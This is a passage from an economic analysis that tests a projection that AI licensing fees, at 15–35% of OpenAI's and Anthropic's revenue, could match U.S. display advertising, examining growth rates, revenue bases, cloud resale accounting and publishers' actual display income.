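Anthropic had to disclose its finances because it plans to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 2 November, ten days before Mather's estimate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $17 billion for the third quarter and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of the year.

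The $81 billion in the headline is annualised revenue. Anthropic calculates it by taking what customers paid for usage over the latest 28 days and for subscriptions over one month, then scaling both up to a year. Anthropic cautions that the figure is neither a forecast nor revenue under standard accounting rules.

Press reports put OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). They put its annualised revenue at the end of November at about $50 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

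The table applies Mather's percentages to three figures for the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The twelve-month figure is an estimate, with the missing quarters filled in using OpenAI's reported $13 billion for 2025 and Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of that year. This relies on the assumption that neither company's revenue fell from one quarter to the next.

| Combined revenue | Amount | 15% | 35% |
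|---|---|---|---|
| Earned in the twelve months to September 2026 | $58 billion to $65 billion | $9 billion to $10 billion | $20 billion to $23 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $108 billion | $16 billion | $38 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $131 billion | $20 billion | $46 billion |

Mather's range is already worth tens of billions of dollars a year if "current annual revenue" means annualised revenue. If it means revenue earned over twelve months, the bottom of the range is under $10 billion. The results differ so much because both companies have grown so fast that the past year's revenue is a poor measure of their present size.

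### The break-even point

The revenue AI companies need for licensing to match display advertising is:

AI revenue needed = display revenue / publishers' share

Matching every $10 billion of display revenue therefore requires about $67 billion of AI revenue at a 15% share and $29 billion at 35%. The next table shows how fast AI revenue would have to grow each year for three years from its latest annualised level of $131 billion. The 25% row is the midpoint of Mather's range.

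| Publishers' share | AI revenue needed if display stays at $81.6 billion | Yearly growth | AI revenue needed if display reaches $119 billion | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $544 billion | 61% | $791 billion | 82% |
| 25% | $326 billion | 36% | $474 billion | 54% |
| 35% | $233 billion | 21% | $339 billion | 37% |

These growth rates are somewhat too low, because the display figure is revenue over a year, while the AI figure is the pace reached at the end of the period. To earn the required amount over the twelve months to November 2029, with display at $119 billion, AI companies would have to increase their revenue by 104% a year at a 15% share, 67% at 25% and 46% at 35%.

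Recent growth has been much faster than any of this. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than twelve times its level a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). Its annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, according to company statements that Willison (2026) collected. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic earned nearly 50% more in the third quarter than in the second. Growth of 82% a year is only 16% a quarter, but it would have to continue for twelve quarters.

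Anthropic's revenue growth shows signs of slowing. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* that third-quarter revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter. First-half revenue was $16.3 billion, which implies growth of roughly 150% in the second quarter. Anthropic also warned investors that growth may slow sharply, Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*.

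OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that Anthropic added $10 billion in annualised revenue in October, so it produced all of the pair's growth that month. If OpenAI stayed at $50 billion, Anthropic would have to grow by 53% a year for licensing at a 35% share to match a $119 billion display market, and by 109% a year at a 15% share.

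Anthropic's contracts suggest that it still expects to become much larger. EconoTimes reports purchase commitments and leases of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year, nearly all for computing. Anthropic could not pay for that from its present revenue. The commitments reflect its managers' plans, and the managers could have misjudged demand.

AI companies could grow fast enough for the projection to come true at the top of Mather's range, and possibly at the midpoint. At 15%, with display advertising at $119 billion, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow by 82% a year for three years, and OpenAI's revenue has recently stopped growing.

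### Which revenue the fee should cover

All these figures assume that publishers receive a percentage of everything the two companies earn, but much of that money comes from businesses. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) estimated that business customers provided 80% of its revenue. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, reports that their share of OpenAI's revenue passed 50% in the third quarter, helped by coding tools.

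If those proportions still hold, consumers account for about $16 billion of Anthropic's annualised revenue and $25 billion of OpenAI's, or $41 billion in total. Mather's 15% of all revenue comes to $20 billion, nearly half of what consumers pay, and its 35% comes to $46 billion, more than consumers pay in total. The upper end of the range is therefore possible only if business customers contribute too.

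Only some business revenue should be included. A bank whose analysts ask a chatbot about company news is using publishers' work at least as much as a teenager who wants help with an essay. But Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest driver of the company's growth, and publishers have a much weaker claim to that revenue.

The right revenue base also depends on what the licence permits. Every product built on a model benefits from its training, so the fee for a training licence could reasonably be a low percentage of the company's whole revenue. The fee for a retrieval licence could be a higher percentage of revenue from the products that fetch articles. Yahoo's agreement with the ILC is closer to a retrieval licence, because it covers one answer service and ties the fee to "demand-side revenue". Mather's training-data calculation would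 better fit a fee based on the whole company's revenue.

A fee on all revenue has practical advantages, because a listed company must publish its revenue and cannot lower the fee by moving customers between products. If the fee applied only to answer services, a company could sell one subscription that included chat, coding and image generation, then attribute most of the price to coding. The collective would need the right to inspect how the company divides the price, and would probably have to argue about it every year.

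Another approach would be to divide subscription income according to use. If a service fetched licensed pages for 10% of a customer's questions, the fee would apply to 10% of what that customer paid. The company's logs could provide these percentages. But this would give the company an incentive to fetch fewer licensed pages to reduce its fee, which a blanket fee would not.

Anthropic has no plans to sell advertising, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), so a fee on advertising revenue would collect nothing from it. A collective would need to charge such a company on revenue from subscriptions and usage, even if "demand-side revenue" turns out to mean advertising in Yahoo's case.

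### Cloud resale and other companies

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. If a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic may report either $100 of revenue and a $20 expense or $80 of revenue, depending on which company counts as the seller under accounting rules. A 15% fee on revenue would bring publishers $15 in the first case and $12 in the second.

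In *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Futurum Group expected this choice to determine whether Anthropic's published accounts would resemble its annualised figures. Blake reports that OpenAI's annualised figure went from about $70 billion to $50 billion, partly because of a different accounting treatment. Applying Mather's percentages to that $20 billion difference would give $3 billion to $7 billion a year.

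Adding OpenAI's revenue to Anthropic's does not count cloud sales twice. Some revenue would be counted twice if a collective also charged the cloud companies or, as Farchy and Blain propose, businesses that build on other companies' models. A workable licence would have to charge only one company in the chain, or let each company deduct what it pays to the next.

Leaving out the other AI companies, by contrast, makes the potential market look smaller. Google, Microsoft and Meta all have AI products that use publishers' work. If including such companies raised revenue by half, the starting figure would be about $197 billion, and the growth needed at a 25% share would fall from 54% to 34% a year.

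Google's contribution is hard to define. Its AI summaries appear within a search engine that earns money from advertising, so someone would have to decide how much of the advertising revenue counts as AI revenue. IAB and PwC put total American search advertising revenue at $114.2 billion in 2025. A 15% fee on that would be $17 billion, almost as much as 15% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue. But publishers have little leverage over Google as long as blocking its crawler also reduces their search traffic.

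### One country's advertising

The comparison also measures AI companies' worldwide revenue against advertising in the United States alone. The arithmetic is sound, but this makes the licensing market look bigger than a comparison within one country would. If, for illustration, half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue came from American customers, that half would have to grow by 93% a year to match U.S. display advertising at a 25% share.

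Applying a percentage to worldwide revenue also assumes that publishers can collect the fee worldwide. The legal right to payment differs between countries, and an American collective may not hold the rights to license a Japanese newspaper's articles when a chatbot uses them to answer Japanese readers. The chatbot's operator might then owe the fee on its Japanese revenue to a different organisation, or owe no fee at all.

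### How much display revenue publishers receive

Display advertising is a familiar benchmark for publishers, but most of the money goes to other companies. The ten largest sellers took 84.1% of all U.S. internet advertising revenue in 2025, up from 80.8% in 2024, according to IAB and PwC, which do not give the same breakdown for display.

Companies outside the top ten earned about $47 billion across all advertising formats, so they earned at most that much from display. If their share of display matched their 15.9% share of the whole market, they earned about $13 billion from it. Their share of display could be larger, since a few companies dominate search. But many of these smaller sellers are retailers, games companies and advertising networks, so publishers received only part of the money.

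Licensing could therefore match publishers' display income long before it matched the whole display market. A payment of $13 billion would be about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's current annualised revenue. That is more than twice the highest estimate of the share of revenue OpenAI paid for content in 2025, but a payment of that size would not require further growth in AI.

By the same reasoning, a licensing market of $119 billion would far exceed lost advertising revenue. If all of it went to the ILC's 3,000 or so members, many of which are small websites, they would receive nearly $40 million each on average. Licensing revenue on that scale would make the industry several times larger than it is now, when it depends on display advertising. This is a reason to ask for stronger evidence than a comparison with a well-known market, though it does not prove the projection wrong.

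Licensing money would also go to different publishers. Display income depends on how many people visit a site, whereas the ILC's rules base payment on how an AI product uses the site's content. A celebrity news site with millions of readers could lose advertising income and gain little from licensing, while a specialist publisher with few visitors could earn well from it.

### What changes the result most

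The next table starts from a 25% share, a display market of $119 billion and annualised AI revenue of $131 billion, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Yearly growth needed in the revenue that pays the fee |
|---|---|
| Other AI companies add half as much revenue again | 34% |
| Display stays at its 2025 level | 36% |
| Publishers receive 35% | 37% |
| No change | 54% |
| AI companies earn the required amount over a full year | 67% |
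| Publishers receive 15% | 82% |
| Only American revenue counts, and it is half the total | 93% |
| Only consumer revenue counts | 126% |
| Publishers receive 4.4%, the highest estimate for OpenAI in 2025 | 174% |

The share of revenue that publishers receive is the most important factor if the range of possible shares includes what AI companies pay now. At 4.4%, AI revenue would have to reach $2.7 trillion, about nine times all U.S. internet advertising in 2025. At 1.2%, the lower estimate for OpenAI that allows for deals with no published price, it would have to reach nearly $10 trillion. Within Mather's range, however, the type of revenue the fee applies to matters more than the percentage. A 25% fee on consumer revenue alone equals about 8% of the two companies' total revenue.

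The projection also assumes that publishers' share of AI companies' revenue stays the same as that revenue grows. Under the flat fees common in today's contracts, the share would shrink, so fast growth at OpenAI and Anthropic helps publishers only if they first persuade the companies to pay a percentage of revenue.
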